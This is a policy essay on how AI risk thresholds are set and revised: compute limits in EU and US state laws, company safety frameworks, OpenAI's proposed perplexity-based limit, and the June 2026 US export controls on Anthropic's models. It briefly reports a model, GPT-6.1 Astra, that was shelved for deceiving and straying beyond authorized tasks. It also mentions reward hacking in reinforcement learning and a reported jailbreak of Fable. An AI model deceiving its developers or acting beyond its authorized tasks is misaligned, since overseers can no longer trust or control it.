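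Developers can also improve a model's performance after training by letting it reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari gives a hypothetical example of a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24 if the model uses more computation at run time. None of the threshold rules that Ansari surveyed imposes any duty on run-time computation. The state laws also count only the computation used for training and later modifications.

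Counting compute can be difficult even within training. If a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single system, a regulator could count one model's compute (10^25) or the total (10^26). Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model in a combined system because that is more practical, and they found no evidence that developers were combining models to avoid a threshold. They admit that this rule could let a company hide compute, and that regulators might then have to count the total.

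### Two baselines, two directions

All of this seems to be a reason to lower the threshold, but the largest training runs are also growing, which is a reason to raise it. How far the threshold should move depends on what it is meant to keep constant.

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold of 10^26 FLOP because models above it have a dangerous capability, and the compute needed for that capability halves every eight months. After three years, or four and a half halvings, developers would need about one twenty-third as much compute, so the threshold would have to fall to about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP to cover the same capability.

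Now suppose the legislature chose 10^26 because only the leading developers could reach it, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year. After three years, the largest runs would be 64 times larger, so the threshold would have to rise to 6.4 × 10^27 to cover only the same leading group. Two legislatures that started with the same threshold would end up with thresholds about 1,450 times apart.

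More recent estimates change the figures but not the conclusion. Erben and colleagues estimate that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* puts the growth at a factor of 350 million over 13 years, or about 4.5-fold a year. Efficiency is harder to measure because experiments on the largest models are prohibitively expensive, so the eight-month figure is only an assumption.

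| What the threshold keeps constant | Assumed rate | 10^26 becomes, after three years |
|---|---|---|
| The capability it covers | Compute needed halves every 12 months | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| | Every 8 months | 4.4 × 10^24 |
| | Every 6 months | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| The leading group it covers | Largest runs grow 4-fold a year | 6.4 × 10^27 |
| | 4.5-fold | 9.1 × 10^27 |
| | 5-fold | 1.3 × 10^28 |

As long as training becomes more efficient and the largest runs keep growing, the two baselines require moving the threshold in opposite directions. The Commission has to choose a baseline to know which way to move the threshold, and could then use better data to decide how far. An unchanged threshold drifts away from both baselines, because it covers more and more models that are far behind the leaders and misses models with abilities that once put a developer under the law.

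The laws mostly aim to cover the most advanced models at any given time. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models, and California's Department of Technology must advise on keeping the law's definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development." Yet both laws exist to prevent serious harm, and a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one. The EU's revision clause gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it if the aim is to cover a fixed capability. More efficient hardware makes larger training runs affordable, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the most advanced models.

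Raising the threshold in step with the leading developers' compute would exempt some very capable models. Under the original assumptions, a developer could use almost 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP after three years without being covered. Three years of better methods would make that compute as effective as about 1.4 × 10^29 FLOP today, roughly 1,450 times the original threshold.

Erben and colleagues have two good arguments against lowering the threshold instead. First, a lower threshold would cover many older models that probably pose little risk, unless the law also excluded models developed before a certain date. Second, society adapts, so a model that can find flaws in companies' software becomes less dangerous once the companies have used AI to repair them. The level of capability a law needs to cover may therefore rise over time, though more slowly than the abilities of the leading models.

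The weight given to adaptation should depend on the danger. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but protecting people against a new pathogen can take years. A regulator who raises the threshold because society has adapted should have to show that adaptation for each of the main risks the law covers.

A legislature could keep both baselines by using two thresholds. The higher one would rise with the largest training runs and trigger full outside testing, which needs scarce staff. The lower one would fall as training became more efficient and trigger lighter duties, such as reporting incidents and securing the model against theft. The lower threshold would eventually cover very many models, so this works only if its duties stay light.

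### Using compute as a first filter

These problems would rule out training compute as the sole test of which models are dangerous, but its defenders don't propose using it that way. Ansari calls compute thresholds a useful way to pick out models for closer examination but not a complete system of regulation. Erben and colleagues similarly argue that the AI Act's threshold doesn't have to be perfect, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold.

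This is the best argument for a compute threshold, and it fits the European law much better than the American ones. In California and New York, the law doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, regardless of its results on capability tests, and no official can extend the law to include it. The states therefore need to revise their thresholds more often than the EU does, but they have made them harder to revise.

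The European safeguard also depends on the Commission using it. According to *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026), the Commission gave lower priority in February 2026 to writing the criteria for designating individual models. If the Commission neither updates the threshold nor designates models below it, the European filter will be almost as rigid as the American ones.

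### Regulating the company instead

A law could also apply to a company because of its size or AI spending, regardless of how much compute went into each model. This would avoid several problems with counting compute, since a covered company couldn't escape its duties by distilling a large model into a small one or by shifting computation from training to run time. Many safety duties, such as protecting employees who report dangers, guarding models against theft and controlling their use inside the company, also concern how a company behaves more than what any one model can do.

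A revenue threshold also goes out of date slowly. With inflation at 3 percent, $500 million loses about 8 percent of its value in three years, while the compute needed for a given capability might fall by more than 95 percent. A threshold based on the dollar cost of compute can be less stable. New York's original bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million, according to an earlier text from the New York State Senate. At 40 percent of top speed, an H100 needs about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. If the market price of renting one had fallen below about $1.44 an hour, the bill would no longer have covered a training run of that size, although the model would be no less capable.

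The main weakness of a revenue test is that a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product could train one of the world's most capable models and still count as small. The test also takes time to cover fast-growing companies that do have customers, because both state laws use revenue from the preceding calendar year. A company that first passes $500 million during 2027 won't have the heavier duties until 2028. A test based on spending on AI research would cover the start-up earlier, but regulators would have to decide what counts as AI research, and companies would have a reason to label that spending as something else.

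California and New York still rely on compute thresholds more than on company-based regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with the revenue test. But in both states a company must pass the compute threshold before its revenue matters, and even then it must write a safety plan only for its models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue test spares smaller developers, but a company earning $5 billion a year from very efficient models could stay below the compute threshold and outside both laws indefinitely.

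To close that gap, legislators could cover any developer that exceeds either the compute threshold or a threshold for spending on AI development. The spending threshold would cover large companies whose models fall below the compute threshold, and the compute threshold would cover smaller companies that train unusually large models. Neither would cover a small company with a cheap but dangerous model, so an official would still need the power to designate such a company.

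## Company capability triggers and OpenAI's proposed common limit

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own safety frameworks, which rely on capability triggers instead of training compute. A company can revise its framework faster than a legislature can change a law, and all three have revised theirs since the start of 2025. Some revisions made the companies' commitments stricter, and others loosened them. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a common capability limit for all developers.

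### How a capability trigger works

All three companies began with much the same plan. Each would name a dangerous capability, test its new models for it, and promise to apply certain safeguards once a model had it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical if it could open new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. *OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, announces a separate document about OpenAI's legal duties in California and the EU. It describes the *Preparedness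 Framework* as the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google runs early-warning tests to get notice before a model reaches one. In April 2026 it added another type of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas.

Anthropic has moved furthest from the original plan. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, matched each capability level with required protections. The company committed to pause if it couldn't put them in place before reaching the next level. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8 and relies more on regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. It still uses thresholds, including a lower one for help with known chemical and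 biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones.

OpenAI's definitions use a dated baseline, which most AI laws lack. OpenAI rates a model High for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. For AI research, OpenAI compares a model's effect with how its researchers worked in 2024. A fixed date avoids the moving baseline of Bankston and Soltani's cost test, so a new model doesn't stay below OpenAI's threshold just because it is only a little more helpful than the previous year's.

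### From definition to activation

OpenAI defined its Critical threshold for cyberattacks in April 2025. One way for a model to reach it is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI hadn't yet worked out what safeguards such a model would need, so it made the cautious option the default, as the ozone treaty did, and promised to halt further development until it had worked them out.

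In February 2026 the company began treating a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High for cyberattacks. Six months later it was testing a stronger model called Astra. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results and advice from experts.

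The model therefore activated the trigger about sixteen months after OpenAI defined it, and the company responded within days, whereas courts took seven years to rule on GPS trackers. But OpenAI launched Astra around the start of September, only about four weeks after its announcement. Whether further tests or new safeguards allowed the launch, the framework left the decision to OpenAI's own leaders, advised by an internal safety group. An outsider can't easily tell whether four weeks was long enough.

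The phrase "cannot rule out" also becomes harder to apply as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risks are below some limit. A test can show this only if the model does badly on it. Once models pass nearly every test, a company has to either assume that they have crossed the threshold or rely on expert judgment. Assuming they have crossed it makes the rule stricter than its wording, while relying on experts makes the result depend on which experts the company asks.

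As late as November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold for biology. It was already treating an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, as having reached the lower threshold, according to its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment on Mythos but doubted that tests for such thresholds would catch a step change in advance. The higher threshold is especially hard to test for because testers can check a model's advice on a known weapon against what experts know, but have nothing to check it against for a weapon that nobody has invented.

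A model's behavior, as well as its capability, can stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do. This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up revenue to keep to its own standards. It also shows a gap in rules based only on capability, since a model could become more dangerous by behaving worse without becoming more capable.

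### Which way the rewrites went

The table lists the main changes to the three frameworks since the start of 2025.

| Date | Framework | What became stricter | What became looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google, version 2.0 | Advice on how well to secure models at each level | Google's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | A new threshold for help to state weapons programs | |
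| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | More attention to misbehaving models inside the company | Mass manipulation dropped; safeguards may change if a rival does less |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | | Less protection required against theft by employees |
| September 2025 | Google, version 3.0 | A new level for harmful manipulation | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | Regular risk reports and outside review | The pledge to pause even if rivals don't |
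| April 2026 | Google, version 3.1 | Tracked levels and a higher security standard | |

The companies didn't all move the same way. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation as a critical risk. Five months later, Google added a capability level for it. Both were looking at the same technology, so at least one of these changes must come from a difference in judgment or priorities rather than from progress in the technology.

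Google's changes mostly made its framework stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis in the newsletter Frontier Risk, calls the latest version an improvement but its new governance section thin. Google still relies on its own judgment, with little accountability to outsiders.

OpenAI and Anthropic improved how they look for danger but weakened some of their promises about what they would do if they found it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum GreaterWrong, credits the 2025 version with clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment," because the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

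The timing of Anthropic's May 2025 change shows the weakness of letting a company set its own rules. On May 14 Anthropic narrowed the part of its security standard that dealt with its own employees. Eight days later it activated the standard for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since guarding a model against the engineers who run it is very hard. But Anthropic needed nobody else's consent to make the change, whereas a legislature would have to explain why it relaxed a law for one company eight days before the law applied to that company.

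METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve explain how they will update their framework, but only eight describe conditions under which they would halt development. By contrast, the American compute laws impose binding duties, but their compute thresholds are hard to change.

### When a rival does less

Part of the loosening comes from competition. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

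Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its original pledge. It argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Its policy now has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Since February 2026, Anthropic has promised a delay only if it leads its rivals and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

OpenAI's clause on rivals can bring back the moving baseline that its definitions exclude. OpenAI measures capability against 2021, but under this clause it measures safeguards against whatever the least careful competitor has just done. The serious argument for such clauses is that once one company sells a model that helps people attack power grids, a second company adds little danger by selling another and protects few people by holding back. But the same argument applies to every later release. The second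 company's release becomes the new normal, a third company goes slightly further, and each can truthfully claim to have added little.

No company can solve this problem alone, because the clauses address a real disadvantage. A shared limit would remove that disadvantage for every company that kept to it.

### A limit relative to people

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limit would move over time, and could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman think the limit is necessary even if engineers learn to align AI perfectly, because people may be unable to control something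 far beyond their understanding.

This proposal resembles equilibrium adjustment because it treats AI and humanity as two sides and would keep the distance between them within bounds. It differs from Kerr's theory because that distance would be new. People are used to a balance in which no machine is smarter than they are. Altman and Brockman would let developers upset that balance in agreed steps as long as people stayed in control, so their baseline is human control rather than equality.

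As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obey it, or what would happen if one didn't. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been firmer about enforcement in an essay on September 6. He wanted voluntary commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*.

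### How perplexity works

Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ." Pachocki had made the case for it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity describes how much a text surprises a model. The model reads the text one token at a time and, before each token, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester records the probability it gave to the one that actually came. For *n* tokens with probabilities *p₁* to *pₙ*:

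perplexity = exp( −(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *pₙ*) / *n* )

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability. Suppose a text has three tokens, and a model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is about 4, the same average uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have 1.

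OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or loss, which is the average before taking the exponential. It measured this for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. The table converts some of Pachocki's figures, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 |
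| Where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 |

Small differences in this number can accompany very large differences in ability. Nobody knows in advance which abilities will appear at which value, so developers could agree on a limit of 0.70 without knowing which abilities it would allow.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, because a better training method lowers a model's perplexity even if the developer uses no more compute. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), considers it a much better guide than compute for this reason. Testers can also keep using perplexity after models have passed every exam, since no model predicts text perfectly.

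Perplexity is an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, though. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models of the time. By this measure, AI passed people years ago, when it was still far behind them at most useful work. A limit set in perplexity would therefore be an absolute ceiling, and someone would have to decide separately how it relates to human ability.

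### A sudden drop in 2026

OpenAI's figures also indicate roughly how often developers would have to revisit such a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to them. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one. If a committee met once a year, developers could pass through Pachocki's entire window between two meetings.

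The second line rests on only a few months of data, and its cause is in dispute. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks OpenAI may have been catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years, then applied two years of research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text.

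Broader indexes of capability don't show the same sudden break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note of December 5 in which METR hypothesizes that the mismatch arises because models differ in how well they use additional output. Perplexity measures a single guess at the next token, whereas a model solving a problem may write thousands of tokens and build on them. Developers who agreed on a limit would still have to decide which trend to trust.

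### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but raised three objections to basing a limit on loss.

First, OpenAI's measure covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well, and so misses much of what makes models capable. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports Kaplan's examples, which use Anthropic's internal score for general capability.

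| OpenAI model | Loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz finds the same pattern over a longer period, since OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go more than slightly past GPT-4's loss, they could have made most of the next three years' progress without breaking the agreement.

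Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, he estimated that those with the same perplexity improved 52 percent as fast as the best of these models overall, with a range of 35 to 75 percent. If that applied to the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's improvement would take nearly two years. Ivanov isn't sure it would apply. Companies under a cap would probably put more effort into the second stage, which would make the cap less effective than his estimate suggests. Still, halving the pace would give safety researchers and legislatures a good deal more time.

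Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Nvidia had to slow the links between its chips to get under the export limit, but an AI developer might not have to give up anything. Even a small distortion would matter, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differ by only 0.08. A developer who could shift its result by that amount could hide a generation of progress.

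His third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behavior. When a training task is badly designed, a model can earn the reward by doing something its developer didn't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The shift would resemble the one from CFCs to HFCs, except that reinforcement learning might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced.

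These objections are strong against a limit that uses loss alone, but Pachocki had suggested combining loss with other measurements. Kaplan would add three: a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The two companies' positions are therefore closer than they appear in the exchange. But Kaplan's additions would bring back the difficulties of capability testing, which are part of why a simple number is attractive.

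### Who sets the trigger, and who can check it

| | Company frameworks | OpenAI's proposed common limit |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the trigger | Each company | The developers together, in a way not yet decided |
| Who measures | The company, sometimes with outside testers | Each developer at present |
| Who can check | Reviewers to whom the company gives access | Nobody named |
| Who can loosen it | The company | Presumably the developers together |
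| What follows a breach | Mostly bad publicity | Not decided |

The main advantage of a common limit over company triggers is that it would be harder for one company to loosen. Anthropic rewrote its security standard alone in 2025. Under a shared agreement, it would presumably have had to persuade its competitors, who would have had their own reasons to object. But competitors also share an interest in a lenient limit, and an agreement among the leading companies could leave the public out of the decision. Altman and Brockman accept that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't explain how it would do so.

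The limit would be harder to check than its simple formula suggests. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's warning that readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, so one model may make three predictions for a word where another makes one. An inspector could get around this by giving every company the same secret text and measuring loss per character instead of per token.

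The inspector would also need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which the leading companies normally don't release. If a weak-looking base model became a very capable product, the inspector might suspect cheating, but o1 and o3 show that honest reinforcement learning can produce the same gap. Kaplan's first objection therefore strengthens his second. There is no equivalent of sampling the air for CFCs, so the inspector would have to examine the company's training records.

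Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare ways to decide how dangerous a model is. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody independent verifies the result. Legal thresholds have more authority but are slow and coarse. They prefer an independent body that certifies models against published tests. Such a body could check either a company's capability triggers or a shared limit on loss. For either task, its staff would need a right to access the model without the developer's permission.

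## The US government's improvised controls of June 2026

In April 2026 the US government could test a new AI model before its release only if the developer agreed. That month Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so skilled at finding and exploiting flaws in software that the company tightly limited who could use it. No federal law specified what officials should do when a model reached that level, so they improvised for the next three months.

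| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos and limits access to it |
| May 21 | President Trump calls off the signing of an executive order on AI |
| June 2 | He signs a revised order that sets up voluntary testing |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdraws both |
| June 26 | Commerce lets selected partners use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
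| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on Anthropic |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores both models |
| July 8 | Axios reports that the administration has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |

### Ninety days, fourteen or thirty

The argument over the executive order was largely about how long the government should have exclusive access to a model. The May draft gave it 90 days, while the industry wanted 14 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026). The White House had already invited AI executives to the signing when Trump called it off (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). The order he signed twelve days later allowed up to 30 days, which the law firm A&O Shearman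 describes as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

Under the order, the National Security Agency and other agencies devise classified tests of how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. The NSA's director makes the final decision on whether a model does well enough to be a "covered frontier model." CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* notes that the White House chief of staff also has a role in that decision. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners" that the developer and the government choose together, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

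This is a capability trigger, and it suits the balance between attackers and defenders because defenders who get a model first can repair some flaws before attackers can look for them. But the 30-day period came from a political bargain, and the administration published no estimate of how long the repairs take. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, or the review may be too short to find the risks. The order also left "covered frontier model" undefined and gave agencies until August 1 to define it.

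The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement." An analysis in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because it cited no statute that would allow one. Ten days later, the Commerce Department did cite a statute.

### The letter of June 12

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public that week. It is a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to prevent hacking and other misuse. At 5:21 on Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreigner could use either model. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked at Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

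The letter didn't explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarizes press reports that another American company had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak supposedly gave access to Fable's full hacking abilities.

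Anthropic disputed this. It said the technique was to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, it said, the model had found a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, withdrawing Fable protected hardly anyone. But Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and had seen only a report that it believed was the basis for the letter. A technique that exposes minor flaws in a demonstration might also expose serious ones elsewhere. The government published nothing that would let outsiders judge.

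The general security case is stronger than the case for this particular letter. In its summary of the June order, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) warns that advanced models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with little human help. Mayer Brown, a law firm otherwise doubtful about the letter, thinks the reported abilities give the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. These are good reasons to restrict a model like Mythos, but they don't show that Fable's safeguards had failed.

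The government named no fixed baseline in public. Anthropic argued that its safeguards made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on sale, but that standard would drift in the same way as OpenAI's clause about rivals.

### Export law applied to a chatbot

Lutnick relied on two powers. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department send a company a letter requiring a license for a particular export if the item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had used the same kind of letter to block exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in 2025.

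Chips are physically shipped across borders, but most people use Fable remotely, by sending it questions over the internet. Mayer Brown points out that the department had treated remote use of software as outside export law in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that companies had relied on them widely. Congress was considering a bill to give the department authority over remote access, which suggests that some members thought the department had none. The department had also never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the administration chose not to enforce, covered only models' weights, the numbers a developer would have to copy to move a model elsewhere. The regulation on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

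Because the letter relied on export rules, it restricted foreigners but not Americans, even though the danger depends on whether a user wants to attack a computer system or protect it. Read literally, the letter cut off a Canadian hospital's security staff but left an American criminal free to use Fable. Two weeks later, officials came closer to distinguishing attackers from defenders when they let American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5. That exemption resembles the head start for defenders in the June order, but it didn't cover Fable, the weaker model.

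### Faster than a court, with fewer reasons

The June letter and *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court's phone-location ruling of the same month, are almost opposite ways of adjusting a rule.

| | *Chatrie* | June 12 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to act | Seven years after the search | Days after Fable's release |
| Stated baseline | The privacy people could reasonably expect | None published |
| Reasons | Published opinions, including dissents | An unpublished letter without specifics |
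| Ways to challenge it | Three levels of courts before the ruling | Negotiation, or a lawsuit afterward |
| Time until reversal | Lasts until the Court overturns it | 18 days |

The quick reversal is an advantage. If the letter was a mistake, it affected Anthropic's customers for less than three weeks, while *Olmstead* stood for thirty-nine years. But others can learn from a reversal only if they know why it happened. Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). According to DW, Lutnick wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Another developer couldn't tell from these statements whether it would need a stronger safeguard, a less capable model or better relations with Washington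 to keep its own model on the market.

The last possibility is serious because Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. A comment in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not very alarmed by the model and were punishing the company, though there is no public proof of that. A published explanation would have helped the government as well as Anthropic, since it could have shown that officials would have treated any company the same way.

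A lawsuit was unlikely to settle the question in time. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its powers. The 2018 Act exempts export decisions from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies in court, so challengers have to rely on narrower arguments like this one. The suit was still pending at the end of June, when the department lifted the controls, which probably left the court with little to strike down. Even the FRONTIER Act's right to a hearing might not have helped, because its 30-day deadline is longer than the controls lasted.

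Although it had just lost its best product, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, as long as it does so through a process set out in statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

### Is this licensing?

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that, at the government's request, it would start with a limited preview instead, and the company told officials which partners would take part. According to RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, OpenAI said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default." The administration cleared a broad launch twelve days later.

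Some critics concluded that the government was now licensing AI models. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the supposedly voluntary order had become an involuntary system of preapproval. Adam Conner developed the argument in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and again in October in Lawfare. He grants that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may use it. OpenAI agreed to the government's request two weeks after seeing a competitor lose its models.

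The evidence for this is good but thin, since it consists mainly of two cases in one month. OpenAI changed its plans and made clear in public statements that it would have preferred not to. But "licensing" may make the arrangement sound more orderly than it was. A company that applies for an ordinary license can usually read the requirements, expect a decision by a certain date and appeal a refusal. In June, a developer needed permission but did not have those protections.

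Conner, whose think tank is liberal, accepts that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos. He wants Congress to authorize temporary restrictions, with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. He worries about what officials could do with this power in secret. In his hypothetical example, they approve the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner with early access to a new model before an election, and turn down the Democratic National Committee. No published rule would prevent this.

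### A framework nobody can read

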